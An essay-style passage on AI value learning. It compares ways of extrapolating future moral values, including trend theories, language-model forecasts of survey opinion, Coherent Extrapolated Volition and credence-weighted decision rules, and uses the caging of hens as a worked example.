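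*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, covering 33 questions and surveys from 94 societies. The researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments support each side, and the resulting scores for argument advantage were almost identical in the two countries. Across all 33 questions, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the speed and direction of change, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.54 in the two smaller sets of questions that the team had chosen in advance.

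The published figures also show how often the theory gets the direction right. Of the 30 questions where one side had an advantage in the arguments and opinion moved measurably, opinion moved towards the favoured side on 19. The record is much better where the advantage was 0.3 or more, with opinion moving towards the favoured side on 13 of 16 questions. Many of these successes concern sex and marriage, and some topics appear twice, so they are not 13 separate confirmations.

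The clearest failed prediction was about immigrants' rights. Arguments about fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell in the surveys. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people reacted to the growing number of migrants, which their theory leaves out. Buchanan and Powell's account would predict such a reaction if people saw the newcomers as a threat. The fall in support is also relevant to the expanding circle, because equal rights for immigrants is one of the few topics in the study that test whether concern spreads beyond the nation.

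None of the 33 questions is about animals or prison sentences. The closest to punishment is whether convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free, and opinion on that moved slightly away from the favoured answer. The arguments about cruelty plainly count against caging hens, so the theory probably implies growing opposition to cages. But this assumes that people accept "we should not be cruel" as an argument about hens, which is much of what rules A and B disagree about.

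### Language models as forecasters

A learner might skip theories of moral change and ask a language model what people will think. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tried this with the GSS. He gave a model the past percentages for a question, told it to answer as a social scientist at the time, and asked for a single number. The baselines included repeating the last value, fitting a straight line, and applying two standard statistical methods that continue recent changes.

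In the main test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct forecast 16 measures of opinion for 2024 from a starting point in 2010. The measures included attitudes to abortion, the death penalty, marijuana and the honesty of other people. The average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for simply repeating the last value. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction right for 15 of the 16 measures, or 94 per cent, but his table shows two wrong, which would make it 88 per cent.

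Thirteen of the 16 measures moved in the liberal direction between 2010 and 2024, so a forecaster that always predicted liberal change would have been right 81 per cent of the time. That makes even 94 per cent less impressive than it sounds. The model did correctly forecast falls in trust and in support for gun permits, which such a forecaster would have missed. It underestimated the largest changes, forecasting 46 per cent support for abortion for any reason when the survey found 60 per cent.

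The model's training data may also have contained some of this test's answers. The data ran to September 2021, too early for the 2024 results, but it could have included reports of the surveys of 2012 to 2018. The model may therefore have been forecasting about three years ahead instead of fourteen. Ghenis acknowledges this risk. The same doubt applies to his claim that language models beat statistical baselines by a factor of 2.2 in historical tests.

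For a cleaner test, he used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Both of its forecasts were too high. It predicted 73 per cent support for legalising marijuana, and the survey found 68.5. It predicted that 69 per cent would call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", with a 90 per cent interval from 66 to 72. The survey found 54.7 per cent, down from 62 in 2021 after three decades of growth.

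Simpler methods would have done better on same-sex relations. Repeating the 2021 figure gives an error of about 7 points, half the model's. A least-squares line through the six dates in Ghenis's prompt, which go back to 1973, gives about 61 per cent, while continuing the slope from 2018 to 2021 gives 67. The model's answer looks most like the last of these, so a language model's forecast still depends on a choice of window and pattern, which the designer can't see.

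Ghenis is cautious about the fall, which he suspects is short-term noise in a robust rise from 11 per cent in 1973. The GSS used face-to-face interviews until 2020, a mixture of methods in 2021 and mostly web forms after that, and people may answer sensitive questions more frankly online. The 2024 survey also took place in an election year, when politicians were fighting over gay and transgender rights.

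The change of method probably explains only part of the fall in acceptance. By Ghenis's own figures, acceptance fell one point between 2021 and 2022, when the survey moved mostly online, and six points between 2022 and 2024, when the method stayed broadly the same. Gallup's separate polls also showed some decline. Acceptance fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans and in every age group. It dropped ten points among people under 30, which weakens the case that young people will carry the trend forward. Support for abortion rights, however, kept rising. It is too early to tell whether the decline in acceptance will last.

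Ghenis also used GPT-4o to make forecasts for 2100. By then, 80 per cent of Americans are forecast to accept same-sex relations (80 per cent interval: 69 to 91) and 55 per cent to oppose the death penalty (32 to 78). The interval for same-sex relations is no wider than the one for 2050, even though the forecast looks 50 years further ahead. In his tests, 90 per cent intervals contained the result only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. He treats the long-term forecasts as predictions to check later rather than as reliable projections.

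Ghenis would prefer to forecast what people would value under stated conditions, such as material abundance and time to deliberate. He thinks income differences among Americans give a hint, since 67 per cent of the top income quarter accept same-sex relations and only 43 per cent of the bottom quarter do. This resembles Buchanan and Powell's view that people sympathise more widely when they are secure. But he admits that education or city life could explain the gap. Making everyone richer also may not give them the opinions of people who are rich today.

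### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

The GSS began in 1972, so it can't be used to test forecasts a century ahead, but language models trained only on old texts might be. One version of Ranke-4B, from researchers at the University of Zurich, has training texts that stop in 1913, and another model, talkie, has training texts that stop in 1930. Unlike ProgressGym's century models, these two were trained on old texts from the start, so in principle they contain no information about how the twentieth century turned out.

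A tester could ask the 1913 model for the probability that British women would have the vote by 1930, or that any country would forbid parents to hit their children by 1980. The penalty for each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Women won equal voting rights in Britain in 1928, and Sweden banned hitting children in 1979. The second question is more useful because the two rules differ on it. Young children can't petition or strike, so the narrow form of rule B gives no reason to expect the ban, while rule A does.

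Nobody seems to have published scored moral forecasts from either model. Anyone who tries will have to keep modern text out of the training data, which is hard because libraries often file a modern reprint, including its new introduction, under the original date. Modern ideas can also leak in when an old-text model is taught to answer questions, if the examples come from a present-day system. A bad forecast would be hard to interpret, because the texts of 1913 may have contained no sign of what was coming, or the model may have been too weak to find it.

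The tester's own knowledge is harder to remove. Someone writing questions for the 1913 model knows which changes turned out to matter and will tend to ask about them. A fair list would also include causes that educated people in 1913 expected to succeed but later generations abandoned, such as eugenics and the prohibition of alcohol.

### What a held-out test can reward

Even a clean test gives a designer few independent results. A forecast from 2022 to 2100 covers 78 years. The American imprisonment series is 98 years long, which allows only one separate test at that distance and leaves 20 years for fitting the method. The GSS is too short for even one such test. A method that forecasts opinion well over eight years may fail over eighty, because the causes that stay constant in the short run, such as the arguments people find persuasive, have more time to change.

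Adding questions and countries helps less than it seems to. The 94 societies in Strimling's study trade with one another, watch the same films and lived through the same wars and pandemic, so they don't provide 94 separate histories. Designers also lose independent test data when they use it to adjust their methods. GPT-4o's intervals were too narrow, so Ghenis sensibly widened them by 21 per cent to fit the 2024 results, but those results can't then be used to test the new intervals independently.

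The tests also score a learner only on how well it predicts what came next. Suppose a designer had tested rules A and C on the treatment of farmed animals, using data up to 1961. Slaughter then rose tenfold and cages became normal, so rule C would probably have scored better, and a learner that adopted it would plan for cages. Short-term reversals would cause the same problem. A perfect forecaster in 2021 would have predicted that acceptance of same-sex relations would fall to 55 per cent by 2024. A trend-following value learner with that forecast would have earned the highest possible score by aiming at values less accepting than the ones people held in 2021.

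## Acting when several extrapolations survive

Suppose a learner has to plan egg production even though three extrapolations about hens have survived the designer's tests of simplicity, causal evidence and forecasting accuracy. In the first, concern for animals widens until people reject cages. In the second, people use more and more animals, and in 2100 they want cheap eggs from caged hens. In the third, values have no stable direction, so the best forecast for 2100 is today's divided opinion.

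The designer's credences (degrees of belief) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The learner can recommend a ban on cages, permit new cage farms that will last for decades, or postpone the decision until 2050. If it postpones, farmers can keep their existing cages but can't build more. The invented scores below rate each option by the values each extrapolation predicts for 2100.

| Option | Concern widens (0.5) | Use of animals grows (0.3) | No stable direction (0.2) |
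|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| Permit | −10 | 8 | 2 |
| Postpone | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Postponing does fairly well in the first two columns because we assume that people will know by 2050 which way values are moving and can choose accordingly. It loses six points in the first column, where hens stay in cages for another 24 years, and four in the second, where eggs become more expensive. In the third column, there is no direction to discover by waiting.

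### Reporting the whole range

The learner could show people all the forecasts and leave the decision to them. Psychologists have a method for this called multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied it to a study of 275 women. The study claimed that women at the fertile point of their cycle were less religious if single and more religious if in a relationship.

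The original researchers made several choices when preparing their data, such as which days counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one person counted as single. Steegen et al. listed reasonable alternatives for five of these choices, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 produced a statistically significant effect, including the published analysis.

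A specification curve, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson set out in 2020, plots such results in order of size. A chart below the curve shows which choices produced each result, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the high estimates come from one measure.

For hens, a small grid might contain:

- four measures: polls on animal rights, laws on farm animals, animals killed, and animals killed per person;
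- three weights for imprisonment beside the animal series: none, half and equal;
- three windows, starting in 1961, 1990 and 2008;
- three patterns: the latest value, a fitted line and a fitted curve.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 runs. If the polls began only in 2008, they can't fill the two longer windows, which removes 18 runs and leaves 90.

The share of runs that point one way is not the probability of that outcome, because it depends on which data series the designer includes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every run based on polls or laws forecasts a ban, and every run based on slaughter forecasts cages. Then 36 of the 90 runs, or 40 per cent, forecast a ban. If the designer decides that one slaughter series is enough and drops the figures per person, the share rises to 36 of 63, or 57 per cent, even though the designer has learned nothing new about the future.

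Many of the runs are also near copies of one another. A forecast that repeats the latest value is the same for every window, so 27 of the runs in the full grid contain only nine different forecasts. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. As an alternative, they describe treating a result as possible if at least one justified run produces it. They concede that readers and authors find this unattractive because it seldom yields a firm conclusion.

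People can also disagree about which runs are justified. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in which one team used a specification curve and found little connection between digital technology and teenagers' well-being. Critics ran their own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative connection for girls who used social media.

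Some of the variation may come from mixing different questions. If the learner's task is to forecast whether cages will be legal in 2100, the number of animals killed is weak evidence, and a designer could reasonably remove both slaughter series. All 36 remaining runs would then forecast a ban. This apparently strong agreement would come from the designer's decision to have the learner extrapolate from laws and attitudes instead of conduct.

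A multiverse helps the designer see which choices matter. In this grid the result depends only on the measure, so arguing about the window is pointless. But a person who reads the results must still choose between a ban and a permit. A learner acting alone could choose the option with the best worst case. That would favour postponing, whose lowest score is 1, compared with −8 for a ban and −10 for permitting. But under that rule, a single extrapolation in which delay was disastrous would rule out postponing, however unlikely that extrapolation was.

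### Acting only where the extrapolations agree

A more modest learner would act only when every surviving extrapolation supported the same step. It could vaccinate hens against disease, which spares them suffering and makes eggs cheaper. It could do nothing about cages, because the extrapolations disagree about which of any two options in the table is better. Like the rule that requires every domain to agree, this one often gives no answer.

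The best-known proposal that relies on agreement extrapolates people's wants rather than history. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but in another sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's volition. A superintelligent machine would work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act where these predicted wants agreed.

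Yudkowsky's machine works out what people would think after certain improvements, which may never happen, whereas a trend-following learner predicts what they will think in 2100. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives two reasons against predicting the opinions of a distant future. The machine's own actions would affect those opinions, and people might by then have damaged their minds by accident. The first reason also applies to the hens. If the learner forecasts that people will accept cages and fills the country with them, the forecast may come true partly because people have grown used to seeing cages.

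Yudkowsky uses history as a warning. He thinks morality has improved greatly over a few thousand years, and he wants the machine to discover which normal practices people would come to see as crimes. One of his candidates is keeping chimpanzees in cages.

He names three things that weaken an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would want. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Coherence means strong agreement among volitions with little spread or muddle. It is not a majority vote, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

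This could help the hens. Many shoppers dislike cages but buy the cheapest eggs anyway, which suggests a muddled preference, while a minority strongly opposes cages. Arbital argues that even a small group strongly opposed to harming animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from the harm in a world with superintelligent machines. That argument is weaker today, when cheap eggs matter a lot to poor households. The hens get no vote, which Arbital defends partly by arguing that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange and that people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them.

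Agreement may be rare even among well-informed people. Arbital proposes that the machine leave alone anything people would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings. This works for pizza because nobody suffers from someone else's choice of topping. But if people would still disagree about keeping hens in cages, leaving the matter alone would keep millions of hens in cages.

Yudkowsky's provisional rules require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't urge everyone to eat it but should perhaps stop people from destroying it. The distinction is harder to apply to a ban on caging hens. The ban prevents farmers from using cages, so it might need only modest agreement. But a farmer could say that it forces the whole country into one way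 of producing eggs and therefore needs a great deal of agreement.

Nobody can yet carry out this procedure. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that it "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" and propose that designers first hold machines to accuracy, honesty, competence and respect for law. Those standards seem sensible, but where both kinds of egg farm are legal, a learner could plan either one and still meet them.

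### Averaging by credence

A learner might keep all three extrapolations without ranking them. Spizzirri (2026) explains in *The Specification Trap* why this only delays the difficulty. A system with several goals can discard any option that is worse than another on every goal, but to pick one of the rest, it must weight the goals, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. In the hen table, no option is worse than another in every column, so the learner can't discard any.

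The obvious way to weight the columns is by credence. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Where the theories' scores are comparable, a person should multiply each theory's score for an option by their credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Applying the rule to forecasts of future values is a further step, since a forecast is not a moral theory, but the arithmetic is the same:

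- Ban: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) + 0.2 × 0 = 2.6
- Permit: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = −2.2
- Postpone: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

The learner should postpone, though postponing is not the top-ranked option under any of the three extrapolations. A ban ranks highest under the first, and permitting cages ranks highest under the other two. A learner that followed only its most probable extrapolation would choose the ban.

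Hedging is often sensible, even though it can look like a mistake. The philosopher Frank Jackson describes a doctor with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first would partly relieve it. One of the other two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should plainly give the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three.

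A more serious problem is that assigning credences brings back the choice the learner was trying to avoid. If the designer moves 0.05 of credence from the second extrapolation to the first, the ban scores 3.5 and beats postponing. It would be hard to justify 0.50 over 0.55 from the historical record, because the surviving extrapolations all fit it reasonably well.

Equal credences don't solve this either. If each of the three extrapolations gets a third, postponing wins. But the first extrapolation could be divided into three, in which concern widens through argument, greater security or political pressure. If all five extrapolations then get equal credence, widening concern has 0.6 in total and the ban wins by 4.4 to 3.4.

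The scores also have to share a scale. Ten points for sparing hens from cages and eight points for cheap eggs are comparable only if somebody has decided how much a hen's suffering counts against the price of eggs. If the stakes in the first column were 30 per cent higher, the ban would win by 4.1 to 4.0. The weight given to a chicken's welfare, which determined whether total welfare had risen or fallen since 1961, therefore also affects whether the ban wins. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that some values have no common measure, so that no correct weights exist.

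For theories without a common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest adjusting the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance. After this adjustment, postponing still comes first in the hen table, but the ban's score falls almost to that of permitting cages. The third extrapolation gives the options similar scores, and the adjustment magnifies the small difference between them until it counts for as much, per unit of credence, as the difference between 10 and −10 in the first column.

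Bargaining is an alternative to averaging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates trade votes. Delegates who care greatly about one decision can spend most of their influence on it. Those for widening concern might win a ban by giving way on something else, perhaps to delegates for the third extrapolation, who have little at stake over cages. The outcome depends heavily on the bargaining rules. A note added to Arbital's page in 2023 accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a version in which every party has some chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Under that rule, a group with 1 per cent of the seats that wanted to make everyone else miserable could extract huge concessions in return for holding back.

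### Postponing irreversible steps

Postponing had the highest average score because delay carried a fairly small penalty and the scoring was based on the assumption that people would learn something by 2050. Yudkowsky also favours waiting when the future is hard to predict. He wants the machine to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess.

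The policy has clear advantages for irreversible steps. A farm company that builds cages to last until 2080 will lobby to keep them, and a government that changes its mind may have to buy the company out, as Parliament bought out the slave owners. A learner that waits avoids creating such interests based on a low-confidence forecast.

Waiting is worthwhile only if it is likely to produce useful evidence. Support for animal rights and the number of animals killed have risen together before. If both keep rising until 2050, the first two extrapolations will each have 24 more years of supporting data, and the learner will be no closer to a decision.

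Most of the harm from delay falls on the hens. On a farm with a million caged hens, a 24-year wait means 24 million hen-years in cages. That counts as much as about 8 million human years of comparable distress if a chicken's weight is 0.332, or about 48,000 if it is 0.002. In the table, the penalty for delay is six points if concern widens. If it were 7.6 or more, postponing would no longer score higher than the ban.

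In 1792, for example, the House of Commons voted to end the British slave trade, but only after Henry Dundas had persuaded members to add the word "gradually". Members who voted for delay may have seen it as the moderate choice, but British ships carried several hundred thousand more people into slavery in the 15 years before the ban. Historians disagree about whether an immediate ban could have become law.

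"Irreversible" needs a clear definition. Planners can have a cage removed later, but that doesn't help a hen that has already spent her whole life in it. A learner that counts only what future planners can't undo will treat keeping existing cages as a safe default, while one that counts what individual animals can't recover from will favor removing hens from cages while it waits.

A temporary ban would do this. The government could forbid cages until 2050 and then review the law. Suppose this option scores 9 if concern widens, −3 if the use of animals grows and 0 if there is no stable direction. Its average is 3.6, slightly better than postponing. The figures are invented, but I think the reasoning behind them is sound. If the ban is a mistake, a later government can compensate people for the higher price of eggs, but nobody can compensate the hens if the mistake was to delay. This is a moral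 argument, though, and can't be derived from trends in laws or slaughter figures.

### Relying on reasons

A learner could give moral arguments a larger role and use history only as a source of examples. Qiu and colleagues briefly describe such an approach in Appendix A.5 of the ProgressGym paper, in which machines would help people with moral philosophy instead of extrapolating from data. They argue that new work in moral philosophy has been about as important to moral progress as broader social change.

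For hens, the reasoning might start from the premise that causing severe suffering for a small benefit is wrong. Evidence about hens' behaviour and physiology would help establish how much they suffer in cages, and farm accounts would show how much money the cages save. If the suffering is severe and the saving small, cages are wrong. People could dispute any of these steps, but they would be arguing about hens rather than about the choice of windows and half-lives.

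The learner could then use history for test cases. Defenders of the slave trade said that Britain would be ruined without it, and egg producers may say something similar about cages. The learner could check whether such predictions came true in other industries. It could also study failures such as eugenics, which educated people once supported with arguments they considered scientific and humane, so a persuasive argument isn't enough.

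The main advantage Qiu and colleagues claim for this route is that it could explain how new moral concepts arise, which is hard to do by extrapolation. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against other species, so no 1960 questionnaire could have tracked opinion on it. But someone reasoning about why racial prejudice is wrong could have asked whether the same objection applied to the treatment of animals.

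Reasons also adapt better than rules when circumstances change. The European Union banned barren battery cages from 2012 but still allows larger cages with perches and nests. A learner with a fixed rule against "battery cages" would have to accept these, while one that understood the objection to close confinement could ask whether it still applied. Similarly, Spizzirri argues that if a machine trained to respect consent learns how to win people's trust, they may agree to everything it does without choosing freely.

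The ProgressGym appendix offers little evidence that machines can reason well enough about ethics. One of the studies it cites, by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, trained a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett had to pick his real answer from a set of five and were right only about half the time. This shows that the model could imitate a philosopher's views convincingly, but not that it could discover something the philosopher had missed. Language models have improved greatly since then, but better imitation would not settle whether they can reason well enough about ethics.

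The central objection is that a machine learns what counts as a good reason from the writings of some period. Kazeev and Phan point out that systems trained on human text reproduce its prejudices. A machine built in Archimedes' Syracuse could have been trained on Aristotle, who argued that some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the ability to deliberate. Aristotle was one of the most respected thinkers of the age, and he gave premises, inferences and replies to critics. The machine's conclusion would have matched majority opinion, and the quality of the argument would have made that opinion harder to question.

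Yet Aristotle also reports in the same book that some people considered slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust, since it rested on force. A learner that followed majority opinion would have ignored them, but one that assessed arguments could have noticed that Aristotle's claim about natural slaves was partly factual, and that it was false of the educated captives whom Greeks bought and sold. The best reply to the objection is that the texts of a period usually contain some of the material needed to criticise it, and a critic can begin with their false factual premises. But evidence alone can't correct a mistaken view of what matters, such as the belief that a hen's pain has no moral importance.

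Researchers could test part of this with the language models trained only on texts from before 1913 or 1930. They could give such a model facts unknown in its period and see whether its reasoning led to conclusions that most of its training texts rejected. To score the answers, they would need to decide which conclusions showed good reasoning. If they based that decision on present opinion, the test would reward the model for agreeing with them.
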